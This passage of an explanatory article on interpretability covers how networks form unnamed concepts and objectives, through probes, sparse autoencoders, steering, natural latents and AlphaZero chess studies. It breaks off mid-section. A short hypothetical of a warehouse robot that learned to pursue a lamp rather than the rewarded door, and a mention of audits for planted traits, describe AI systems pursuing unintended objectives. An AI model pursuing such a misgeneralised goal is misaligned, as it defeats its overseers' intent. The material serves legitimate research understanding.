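# Unnamed concepts and learned objectives: what a trained system's patterns reveal about its categories and its goals

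## What it means to learn a concept, hold a value or pursue an objective

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the network does a task well, such as naming the animal in a photograph or guessing the next word of a text. In the process, the network learns to sort its inputs into categories that nobody specified. Researchers ask whether a network can find concepts or values that people have never named but could use, and whether someone who knew which patterns a network had found would also know what it will pursue.

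A concept is a reusable category or variable that helps its holder predict or act, whether or not a word for it exists. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that a concept need not have a natural human description. Under the test of competence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), whoever has learned a concept can tell which things it applies to and can use it. A child has the concept of addition if she can correctly work out sums she has never seen before, and she may have it only in part, say for positive numbers.

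### From data to directions

Training starts from a loss, a formula that turns the errors in a network's predictions into a number. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces this number, and repeats this over many examples. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers choose the loss, the data and the network's layout, while training determines the intermediate steps between input and output.

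Those steps run through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function and passes on the result, its activation. The list of activations that a layer produces for an input is the network's representation of that input: a pattern of numbers that carries information about it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, traces the study of such lists back to word embeddings, which programs like Word2Vec learned by predicting words from their neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts ended up with similar lists, and features such as tense or gender often lined up with a consistent difference between lists. (Compressing data well and predicting it well amount to the same task, so a system that learns to compress has the same reason to form such patterns.)

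A toy case shows what a "direction" is. Suppose a layer has two neurons and produces these activations for four kinds of text:

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a film | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Praise for a meal | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Complaint about a film | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Complaint about a meal | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Neither neuron separates praise from complaint. Neuron 1, for example, has an activation of 0 both for praise of a meal and for a complaint about a film. The sum of the two activations does separate them, since it is 2 for praise and −2 for complaint. If we plot each text as a point with the two activations as its coordinates, the sum measures how far the point lies along the arrow (1, 1). Subtracting the second activation from the first measures how far it lies along (1, −1), which separates films from meals. These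 arrows are directions in activation space, and a network can represent a concept along one of them even if no single neuron represents it. Real layers have far more than two neurons and, as far as anyone can tell, far more concepts than neurons, so the directions overlap.

The hypothesis that concepts lie along roughly straight directions is less precise than it sounds. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) splits it into three claims: a simple classifier can detect the concept from the model's representation, shifting the representation along the direction changes the output, and the whole representation is a sum of such directions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) notes that when a concept does not lie along a straight line, the effect of shifting the representation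 in a straight line is much less clear.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a finished model's representations. Given the four texts above with the labels "praise" and "complaint", it would learn something like (1, 1). *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what researchers can conclude from a high score, which is less than early users assumed. The probe may have memorised its examples, so one check is to scramble the labels, train again and subtract the second score from the first. A probe can also recover a good deal from the representations of even a network with random weights. Passing such checks shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The researcher also has to pick the property and label examples in advance, so an ordinary probe is poorly suited to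 finding a category nobody has thought of.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that takes a representation *x*, rewrites it as a longer list *z*, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from *z*. Training minimises ‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in *z*, so that only a few entries differ from zero for any one input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) give the intuition in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*: a collection of texts spans many concepts, but a single sentence contains few. To interpret an entry, researchers gather the texts that make it large and ask, usually with a language model's help, what those texts share. The answer is a candidate category. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn against treating such a category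 as free of human theory, because the method assumes that concepts are sparse and lie along straight lines. In the toy table, the categories depend on how many active entries the designer allows per text. With one, the natural solution has an entry for each row: film praise, meal praise, film complaint, meal complaint. With two, the set "praise, complaint, film, meal" rebuilds the numbers just as exactly, and the numbers give no basis for deciding which set is right.

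Steering means changing a representation while the model runs to see whether the output changes. A common method averages the representations of texts that have some trait, subtracts the average for texts that lack it, and adds the difference during generation. In the table, praise averages (1, 1) and complaint averages (−1, −1), so the difference is (2, 2). Adding this to the complaint about a film, at (0, −2), gives (2, 0), which is praise for a film. If the model then writes praise, the category affects its behaviour. The result depends heavily on the choice of examples. A researcher who collected praise only for films and complaints only about meals would get (4, 0), which mixes sentiment with subject, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the same contamination as a risk in real models. Braun studied steering on 36 sets of two-choice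 questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The effects varied from question to question, and in some earlier experiments he reviews, steering backfired. He also found that differently worded training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering therefore does not show that the researcher has found the model's only representation of the trait.

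Information can be present in a model's representation without affecting its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the parts of the representation that belonged to the objects for others flipped the model's answer, although probes could recover little of the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but swapping them no longer changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that only a probe relied on from those that the model's output was also sensitive to. Deleting the second group flipped the output substantially more often than deleting the first.

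For this reason Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter standard from Jacqueline Harding, under which activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the model treat an input as having the property when it does not. Researchers may still mislabel a direction that meets this standard. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a direction's apparent meaning depends on how the researcher's labels happen to line up with the model's own distribution of answers.

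### Three ways for a concept to be unnamed

The claim that a machine has found an unnamed concept can describe at least three situations, some much more surprising than others.

A *wordless* concept has no established human word. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which ran against the habits of top players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo chose it because of some general pattern in the board position that people had not thought of and still have not worked out. That is plausible, but a single brilliant move is weak evidence for a *reusable* category. Whether a concept is wordless also depends on the language. Dutch has the word *gezelligheid* for a certain cosy sociability that English speakers have to paraphrase.

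An *unapplied* concept already has a name, but nobody has used it for the problem at hand. Peng and colleagues give the example of a researcher who knows what surprise is, but doesn't know that surprise in a headline predicts how many people click on it.

An *unlabelled* concept is one that no annotation in the training data marks. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the mid-2010s inspected text-processing networks neuron by neuron and found some neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. People already had words for these features, but the training data did not label them. Networks learn unlabelled concepts all the time, and we can infer little from this about whether machines can extend human thought.

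The tools are biased towards the last two kinds. A language model that labels the entries of a sparse autoencoder can only use existing words, so a category with no word for it will tend to get an approximate label or none. Some definitions have the same bias. Barez and colleagues allow a concept to have no human description, but they define a "feature" as a representation of a human-interpretable concept, and they acknowledge that there is still little research on concepts that are not human-interpretable.

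Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets, H and M. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a region within M for "alien" concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which people could not translate into human terms however hard they tried.

| Region | What lies there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In H, not in M | Concepts people have and the model lacks | Cause as opposed to correlation, for a credit model that an applicant can sway by buying a bird |
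| In both | Concepts people and model share, at least roughly | King safety, in chess engines |
| In M, not in H, but learnable | Concepts people lack and could acquire | Chess patterns that grandmasters picked up from the program AlphaZero |
| In M, not in H, and alien | Concepts people could never grasp | An open question |

The boundaries are less sharp than in the picture. Hewitt and colleagues expect that most concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on inspection, differ between people and machines. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more concepts useful for pure prediction that humans do not use than ones they do. For example, the fine texture typical of sweaters identifies them well, but people ignore it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that little or nothing important to a model's behaviour lies in the alien region. They call this conjecture a precondition for their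 field and acknowledge that they have no argument for its truth.

### Four things called a value

The word "value" causes more trouble than "concept", because people slide between at least four uses of it:

- A concept of what people care about, such as a direction along which texts run from cruel to kind. This is a representation like any other.
- A regularity in human judgements, such as the link between surprise and clicks. It is a fact about people, and it holds whether or not anyone approves of it or any model has picked it up.
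- A preference that a model states when someone asks, or shows when it picks between options. The two-choice questions in Braun's experiments measure this. So, more or less, does the new word that Hewitt and colleagues define for a model's own notion of a good response.
- An objective: what a system's behaviour reliably brings about across changed circumstances.

A system can have a concept without the corresponding objective. OpenAI reported in 2017 that a network trained to predict the text of reviews had a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the writer was pleased. Hewitt and colleagues would rather not call this "sentiment" without qualification, since it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has identified, but it is at least a rough concept of something people care about. The network did not work towards satisfying customers, because its loss penalised bad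 predictions in furious complaints just as it did in rave reviews. Training therefore favoured representing displeasure accurately, but not relieving it. Con artists similarly need a fine sense of what their victims hope for, without aiming to fulfil those hopes.

Loss, reward and objective are also distinct. The loss is the number that training lowers by adjusting the weights. A reward is a score for an action or an answer, and it can come from a rule, a human rater or a second model that imitates raters. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely, and in practice engineers do this by building the reward into a loss. The loss and the reward are parts of the training set-up that an engineer can look up, while the objective is a property of the finished system.

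Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for each crate it brings to the loading door, and a green lamp hangs over that door throughout training. The robot learns to deliver every crate correctly. When someone then moves the lamp to the canteen, the robot takes the crates there. It was rewarded for reaching the door but had learned the objective of reaching the lamp. The training record could not have shown this, because the lamp was always over the door.

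Plain prediction is underdetermined in the same way. Freiesleben notes that a loss fixes the best possible answers only for inputs in the data distribution and leaves the function open everywhere else. He also cites a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and did well until the backgrounds changed.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Showing that networks find unnamed concepts that people can use takes three kinds of evidence. Sparse autoencoders and steering can together show that a category exists in the model and affects what the model does. Comparing the model's categories with human ones can show whether the category is unnamed, and in what sense. Only teaching experiments, or cases where scientists followed a model's pattern to a finding of their own, can show that people can use it. Theory helps with the prior question of which categories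 any good predictor should form.

Establishing what a system will pursue requires different evidence, because a probe or an autoencoder alone can show at most that the system has a concept of what people care about. Theorists can study identifiability, which is whether the available data, even in unlimited amounts, could single out one objective. In training experiments, researchers alter the data and observe how behaviour shifts, so they know what they changed. Audits start from a finished model. Researchers test them on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait, but an audit that finds a planted trait may still miss one that nobody planted. Searches for values that nobody specified fall between the questions of what concepts a system has and what it pursues, because researchers usually first find a regularity in judgements or a preference, and showing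 that either reflects an objective takes separate evidence.

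## Which concepts a compressing learner should form, in theory

Compression and prediction are equivalent because probabilities can be converted into code lengths and code lengths into probabilities. If a learner gives an event probability *p*, an efficient code uses about −log₂ *p* bits for it, which is 1 bit when *p* is ½ and about 4.3 bits when *p* is 0.05. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) recounts the mathematics. Claude Shannon proved that no code can on average use fewer bits than the entropy of the data, which is the average of −log₂ *p* over everything that might occur. A technique called arithmetic coding gets very close to that limit. Anyone who has a binary code can also read probabilities off it by treating each digit as a coin flip, so that a three-digit code word stands for a probability of ⅛. A language model that gets better at guessing the next word could therefore also be used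 to store the same text in fewer bits.

### Eight sensors and a hidden switch

Imagine eight sensors that monitor the same hidden switch and each report 0 or 1. At each reading, the switch is on or off with equal probability, and each sensor has an independent 5% chance of misreporting its state.

Each sensor on its own behaves like a fair coin, so a code that treats the sensors separately needs 8 bits per reading. A shorter code first states the position of the switch, which takes 1 bit. A sensor that agrees with the switch then takes −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.074 bits and one that disagrees takes −log₂ 0.05 ≈ 4.32 bits, for an average of 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.286 bits per sensor. The total is 1 + 8 × 0.286 ≈ 3.3 bits per reading.

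The learner cannot see the switch, but it can use the majority of the eight sensors instead, breaking ties either way. In any reading, at least as many sensors agree with the majority as with the switch, so the code length is at most about 3.3 bits. A perfect code would be only about 0.0005 bits shorter, because the eight sensors together almost always reveal the switch's position.

Whoever decodes the readings also needs the rule, so its length has to be counted once. If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, it produces a net saving after 213 readings. Measuring compression would be pointless if the rule's length were left out. Demski gives the example of the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia. If only the compressed file counted, an entrant could put the entire text into the decompression program and submit an empty file.

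Those 1,000 bits give the learner a latent variable, the position of the switch, which is not labeled in its data. A network that reads the sensors one by one and predicts the next would need much the same variable in a graded form. After a single 1, the probability that the next sensor also reads 1 is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and it rises towards 0.95 as more 1s come in. The network only needs to track how many more 1s than 0s it has seen.

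Compression favours forming this variable but doesn't require it. A table that lists all 256 possible readings with their probabilities compresses the data just as well (better, by those 0.0005 bits), and no entry in it stands for the switch. The table doubles in size with every sensor added, while the rule that uses the switch hardly grows, so limits on memory or data are what give a learner a reason to prefer the rule. Demski warns that even the shortest program that reproduces some data may be an incomprehensible mess rather than anything like a scientific theory of it.

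### Different variables behind the same predictions

The table and the switch are a small case of a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Two theories with entirely different internal structures can make exactly the same testable predictions, in which case no observation can favour one over the other.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a strong version of this for neural networks. Disentanglement means giving each independent factor behind the data its own variable. Suppose a set of pictures shows a dot whose horizontal and vertical positions vary independently, each following the same bell curve. A learner could describe the dot equally well by those two positions or by its positions along the two diagonals, which are also independent, follow the same bell curve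 and generate exactly the same pictures. In the second description, moving the dot sideways changes both variables. A learner that sees only pictures, however many, cannot tell which pair of variables produced them.

The theorem applies to any set of two or more independent factors **z** with a probability density, not just to bell curves. For any such set, infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* make *f*(**z**) distributed exactly like **z** while making every new variable depend on every old one (∂*f*ᵢ/∂*u*ⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all *i* and *j*). So even if a method recovers the original factors perfectly, another set of factors would have produced the same data, and each variable the method recovers depends on every factor in that other set. Researchers had known since 1999 that the sources of a signal generally can't be identified when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues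 added a way to construct an alternative set in which every factor depends on all the original ones.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and the tuning parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. The models were small and the pictures fairly artificial, so the result does not transfer directly to today's language models. The theorem rules out success only for arbitrary data. As *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) restates the point, a learner needs a built-in preference for some solutions over others, and the data must be of a kind for which those solutions are correct.

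Later work identifies conditions that can supply the missing information. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that if the data comes in classes that differ enough from one another, a learner can in principle identify the hidden concepts without assuming anything about their type or about how they generate the data. Where the classes differ too little, some of the concepts may still be identifiable. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) has a theorem for models that predict the next word. It requires that the possible next words be sufficiently diverse and that the preceding text nearly determine the underlying concepts. The model's representation of the text is then approximately

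**f**(*x*) ≈ **A** · (log-probabilities of each concept's values, given *x*) + **b**,

where **A** is a fixed matrix and **b** a fixed vector. In the sensor example, the surplus of 1s over 0s plays this role, since multiplying it by a constant gives the log-odds that the switch is on. With several concepts, though, the matrix mixes them together, and a researcher still has to separate them.

These theorems show that prediction can determine which concepts a learner forms. It is harder to establish whether it has done so in a particular language model, because the theorems' conditions refer to the true underlying concepts, and nobody has a list of those. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that most existing guarantees each apply to only one family of models.

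### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, sidestep the question of which variables are the true ones. They ask which variables one learner can be sure of finding in another. Two learners, Alice and Bob, give the same probabilities to what they observe, which comes in at least two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with a latent variable Λ of their own. Two properties matter:

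- Λ has *mediation* if it accounts for everything the parts have in common, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once Λ is known: P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- Λ has *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work it out: H(Λ | *X*₁) = 0 and H(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where H(Λ | *X*) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who knows *X*.

A natural latent has both properties, redundancy and mediation. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature is redundant because measuring any one region gives a very precise estimate of it. It mediates between distant regions because, once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives practically no information about their motion in another.

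The central theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. This holds because any information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share must pass through the mediator, the only link between them. In the exact case, the redundant variable Λ′ is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. Once the mediator Λ is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the values of Λ′ computed from each are independent too. But these values are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Λ′ can therefore take only one value for each value of Λ.

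Suppose Alice's variable is natural. Bob's variable mediates by assumption, so hers is a function of his, whichever mediating variable he uses. She can be sure of this only if her variable is natural. Bob could use the raw observation *X*₁ as his latent variable, because *X*₁ trivially mediates between itself and *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂ for the same reason. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be computable from either part alone, which is what redundancy means. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same parts, each latent determines the other.

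Real cases meet the theorem's conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell track the errors. In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result (whether heads or tails came up more often), and does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches because the flips are independent once it is known. The median is approximately redundant because both batches nearly always give the same one. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possible coins that are within about 0.03 of fair, whose median is hard to predict. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty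 about the median, which is the mediation error (zero here) plus twice the redundancy error.

The median is not a natural latent. Knowing that both batches came out mostly heads does not make them independent, because 900 heads in one would still suggest about 900 in the other. The table compares this example with the others.

| Variable | Parts of the data | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
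| Temperature | Distant regions of a gas | Approximate | Approximate |
| Bias of the coin | Two batches of 1,000 flips | Exact | Approximate |
| Median flip | Two batches of 1,000 flips | No | Approximate (error 0.058 bits) |
| Position of the switch | Two groups of four sensors | Exact | Approximate (error 0.018 bits) |
| Position of the switch, plus the reading of sensor 3 | Two groups of four sensors | Exact | No |

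Grouping four sensors reduces the uncertainty about the switch to 0.018 bits, compared with 0.286 for a single sensor. The last row shows that a learner's variables can include unnecessary information. A variable that combines the switch with the reading of sensor 3 explains everything the two groups share, but it also records whether sensor 3 misfired. The second group provides no information about that, so another learner doesn't need to represent it.

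### From one concept to many

Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025), the subject of Demski's essay, deals with a whole system of concepts, whereas natural latents deal with one variable at a time. Condensation replaces the aim of compressing everything with the aim of answering many possible questions while retrieving little information. Demski's analogy is an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the goal is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk has to fetch. It therefore helps to give shared material its own notebook. If questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, a separate notebook on those avoids fetching the same pages twice.

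The look-up table for the sensors does badly on this score because the whole table has to be retrieved even for a question about two sensors. *A summary of condensation* gives a richer example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters that in turn form two groups. A model that generates each point from all the earlier ones can match the whole distribution but does badly on most smaller selections of points. So does a model that generates all the points at once from a single block of random numbers. A model with separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the common shape of the clusters does much better. All three models could make the same overall predictions, so Quine's problem left no reason to choose between them, but the retrieval cost provides one.

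Eisenstat proved that if two learners both reach the lowest possible cost for every set of questions, their concepts match when each concept is taken together with the more general ones above it. *Research directions in condensation* calls the version for imperfect learners the objectivity theorem. *Elementary condensation* concludes that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data. This holds only under demanding conditions, because a learner can reach the lowest cost only if a single observation determines every general variable that bears on it, much as redundancy requires. The centre of a tight cluster nearly meets this condition, since one point gives a fair idea of where the centre is. A faint trend that shows only across thousands of observations doesn't meet it for individual observations, but may do so if the learner groups them into large batches, as with the coin.

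### Which unnamed concepts people could translate

Suppose a network has a natural latent for which people have no word. If people assign the same probabilities as the network to the same observations, and have some set of variables that explains everything the parts share, then the network's concept is a function of those variables, so a definition in people's own terms exists. This counts against the "alien" concepts of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, at least for natural latents, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the definition may be or show where in a network to find the concept. For example, a learner could use the raw readings of the first four sensors as its latent variable. Those readings determine the switch almost perfectly, but the learner has no separate variable for it.

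The theorem's assumptions exclude some of the most interesting cases. AlphaGo's estimates of who would win differed from those of the best players, so the theorem, which requires agreement in predictions, does not apply to them. People can adopt a better predictor's probabilities as their own, but they would then need variables that account for those probabilities, and they may not have such variables. Everyday human concepts seldom explain everything that two parts of the world have in common. For example, if a network has picked up on a remaining link between symptoms and blood tests that no human variable covers, its concept may contain information that no combination of human concepts supplies. That information would make the concept a real addition to human thought, but it would also put the concept outside the theorem's guarantee.

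Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide the observations into parts, and some divisions have no natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if the parts share a fixed quantity and are otherwise independent. The guarantee also doesn't cover variables that concern only one part, like the misfiring of sensor 3, no matter how useful they are for predicting that part. Nor does it cover variables that mediate between the parts but are hard to infer from each part alone.

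The theory's assurances are strongest for concepts that recur across the data. Many of these already have names, presumably because their recurrence also makes them easy for people to notice. Whether an unnamed concept can be translated depends on how much of the data it affects and on whether variables people already use capture the relationship it explains.

### Natural or merely convergent

John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, that a wide variety of minds and machines should converge on the same compact summaries, which are useful for prediction. The theorems do not show that the world contains many natural latents or that learners will use them, so this remains a hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions in support. A natural latent contains the least information a mediator can, so a system that has to predict one part of the world from another through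 a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It also contains everything that the parts redundantly reveal, so a system that cannot rely on any single input will tend to track it. They also cite signs of convergence in practice, such as small children learning a new word from a handful of examples and measured similarity between the representations of different networks.

The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, is a weaker alternative. It holds that learners form similar categories when they face similar data and similar pressures, but that this agreement may break down when the architecture or the training changes. The hypothesis draws on an analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs came to look alike because they all had to move fast through water and all inherited a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine and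 look very different. Evidence that similar networks converge fits both hypotheses. Supporting the stronger one would require evidence that very different learners also converge.

Such agreement can break down when someone searches for images that exploit the differences between an image classifier's categories and people's. On ordinary photographs, classifiers group apples with apples, as people do. But a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier confidently report a toaster where people still see an apple with a little noise. Searching for the picture that the classifier rates as most apple-like also leads away from what people would call an apple.

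The natural latents theorem does not guarantee that learners will agree about doctored images. Its error terms are averages over the observations the learners expect, and doctored images are so rare among ordinary photographs that they barely affect the averages. Two learners can therefore satisfy every condition almost perfectly and still disagree completely about an image designed to divide them.

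Fort and colleagues later trained classifiers on several resolutions of the same picture at once and required them to give consistent answers. These classifiers changed their answers only when an image was altered in ways people could recognise. A cloud became a mountain by gaining a dark outline, with its white reused as snow, and an elephant became a dinosaur by turning green and growing spikes. Supporters of the convergent hypothesis take this to show that the human-like category depended on a particular design constraint. But the constraint closely resembles redundancy, since the category has to be recoverable from each resolution separately. A supporter of the natural abstraction hypothesis could therefore say that the classifiers found the human category once training required the property that makes a category natural. The experiment is consistent with both readings, and the same dispute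 extends to whether "good" is a natural abstraction.

### Sensors, scale and purpose

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share categories, the reason is almost entirely that the systems are alike. A learner with a colour camera may form a category for blue, while an otherwise identical learner with a black-and-white camera will not. Someone who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one. Limits on memory matter as well. In the essay's example, a player earns points for black pixels in the top half of a 6 by 6 grid and white pixels in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for every pixel, but one that has to be short will use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the rules instead reward white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle, a short program will need "rim" and "middle", even though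 its view of the grid and its memory have not changed.

According to the essay, if the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to systems with similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical categories.

In the comments, a defender of the hypothesis conceded that learners need to share an environment, but argued that they need similar sensors only while they are weak. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both once their abilities had grown. The defender also argued that systems with different goals and constraints should converge, as long as those goals reward general ability and the systems achieve it, and that a failure to converge under those conditions would count against the hypothesis. The defender's reasoning was that a system can avoid using a natural abstraction only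 by simulating every detail, which is accurate but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using a poor category, which takes little computation but gives wrong answers. Reasoning that is both efficient and correct therefore has to use natural abstractions. The defender also expected each environment to have a discrete set of them, with weaker systems using different selections from it.

Other replies addressed the examples. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, learned to speak through her other senses. If both versions of the pixel game are played on one board, each player has to learn the other's categories to predict the other's moves.

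That last reply works only if there is another player worth predicting. *Abstractions are not Natural* makes a similar point about honeybees, which signal the distance to nectar by dancing. People can learn what the dances mean, but researchers who specifically cared about bees had to study them for years. If convergence depends on one side setting out to learn the other's concepts, it is weaker than "natural" suggests. The defender's version could at least turn out to be false. Testing it would take very capable systems with very different goals, and today's largest models mostly learn from the same human text and pictures.

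The temperature example faces an objection about scale from the philosophy of physics. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists divide the continuous range of molecular positions and speeds into cells, and the underlying mechanics does not determine how large the cells should be. A gas of photons also has a temperature, although no moving molecules produce it. Training data comes from cameras and other instruments built to work at human scales, so models may agree because their data was collected at the same scales. The photon case is a weak objection, since a natural latent only has to be common to the parts of one system and need not have the same physical basis everywhere. The choice of cells is a more serious problem because Wentworth and Lorell assume that the learners already agree on how to divide the world into observations, and learners with different scales or instruments may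 divide it differently.

The effect of purpose can at least be calculated in a simple case. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a small linear network that sees objects with two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They ask whether the direction from circle to square is the same among red objects as among blue ones. Their score α is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so α = 1 means that the network represents shape in the same way whatever the colour. At the end of training,

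α = (1 − √(ν_in · ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in · ν_out)).

ν_in measures how far the inputs entangle shape with colour, relative to how clearly they separate squares from circles, and ν_out measures the same for the outputs the network has to produce. With ν_in = 0.25, a task with ν_out = 1 gives α ≈ 0.33, while a task with ν_out = 0.04 gives α ≈ 0.82. The same data can therefore yield a loose or a fairly consistent concept of shape, depending on the task. The task matters most when the inputs leave the concept ambiguous, and if ν_in is zero, α is 1 whatever the task. The formula holds for two symmetrical properties in a linear network. It describes how a concept is laid out, so a network with a low α may still represent shape in a less tidy form. Yang and colleagues also found that networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear activation function, depend less on the task and more on the inputs.

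## Measurements of how far models' categories match human ones

Nobody has checked the conditions of the natural latents theorem in a large network, so researchers have to test whether networks form the categories that people use. They compare a network's representations with a human standard or with those of another network. An influential early comparison used chess.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

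DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its network, combined with a search through possible moves, plays better than any person. Learning without human games made it a useful test case, because earlier human-like concepts had been found in networks trained on human data. If a network trained on photographs that people have sorted into classes develops a detector for snow, the category may have come from the sorting.

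McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for a wide range of human chess concepts. Conventional chess engines already contain formulas for many of these concepts, from passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) to an overall evaluation of the position, so the researchers didn't have to label positions by hand. They computed each formula's value on a large set of positions, then trained a probe, a weighted sum of a few activations, to predict that value from one layer of the network. They repeated this for every layer and for many copies of the network saved during training.

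Many human chess concepts were easier to predict from AlphaZero's inner layers than from the raw description of the board, so the network had computed something closely related to them. Many became predictable from those layers at about the same early stage of training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was changing quickly, and they developed in much the same way in a second training run. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the human concepts alone. Early in training, material (which pieces each side has left) was the main predictor, while king safety and mobility became important only relatively late.

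The probes' reconstructions tended to be incomplete. This might be because the network uses unnamed concepts, but it might also have a slightly different version of king safety, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Probing cannot settle this, because the researchers trained every probe on values from a human-written formula. AlphaZero could have many concepts that nobody has formulated, and they would not affect any probe's score. McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

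"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" used non-negative matrix factorisation to examine the network without relying on human concepts. This method rewrites activations as sums of recurring parts, without any labels. The paper describes the results as preliminary. Later researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues probed a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). The network picks grandmaster-level moves without searching ahead. In its early layers, their best probes detected concepts such as knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

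The low scores in the last layers show only that named concepts became hard for these probes to read, not that unnamed ones replaced them. Those layers have to produce a move, so they may drop information that the network has already used, or store it in a form the probes can't read.

The same researchers tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on Chess960, dropping from 83.6% to 72.4% on knight outposts, for example. The researchers took this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns, though part of the loss may come from the probes, which were also trained only on ordinary positions. Probes trained on Chess960 alone often did no better, but they had just 240 positions to learn from. The network's own play is better evidence of memorisation,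 since it falls from grandmaster strength to closer to amateur level in Chess960.

### Scoring similarity by shared neighbours

Researchers can compare how two networks represent the same items, without a list of names, by checking which items each network places close together. They cannot compare the activations number by number, because the networks may have different numbers of neurons, and the fifth neuron in one does not correspond to the fifth in the other.

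The mutual nearest-neighbour score, a common measure, is the fraction of an item's *k* nearest neighbours in network A that are also among its *k* nearest neighbours in network B, averaged over all items. It runs from 0 to 1.

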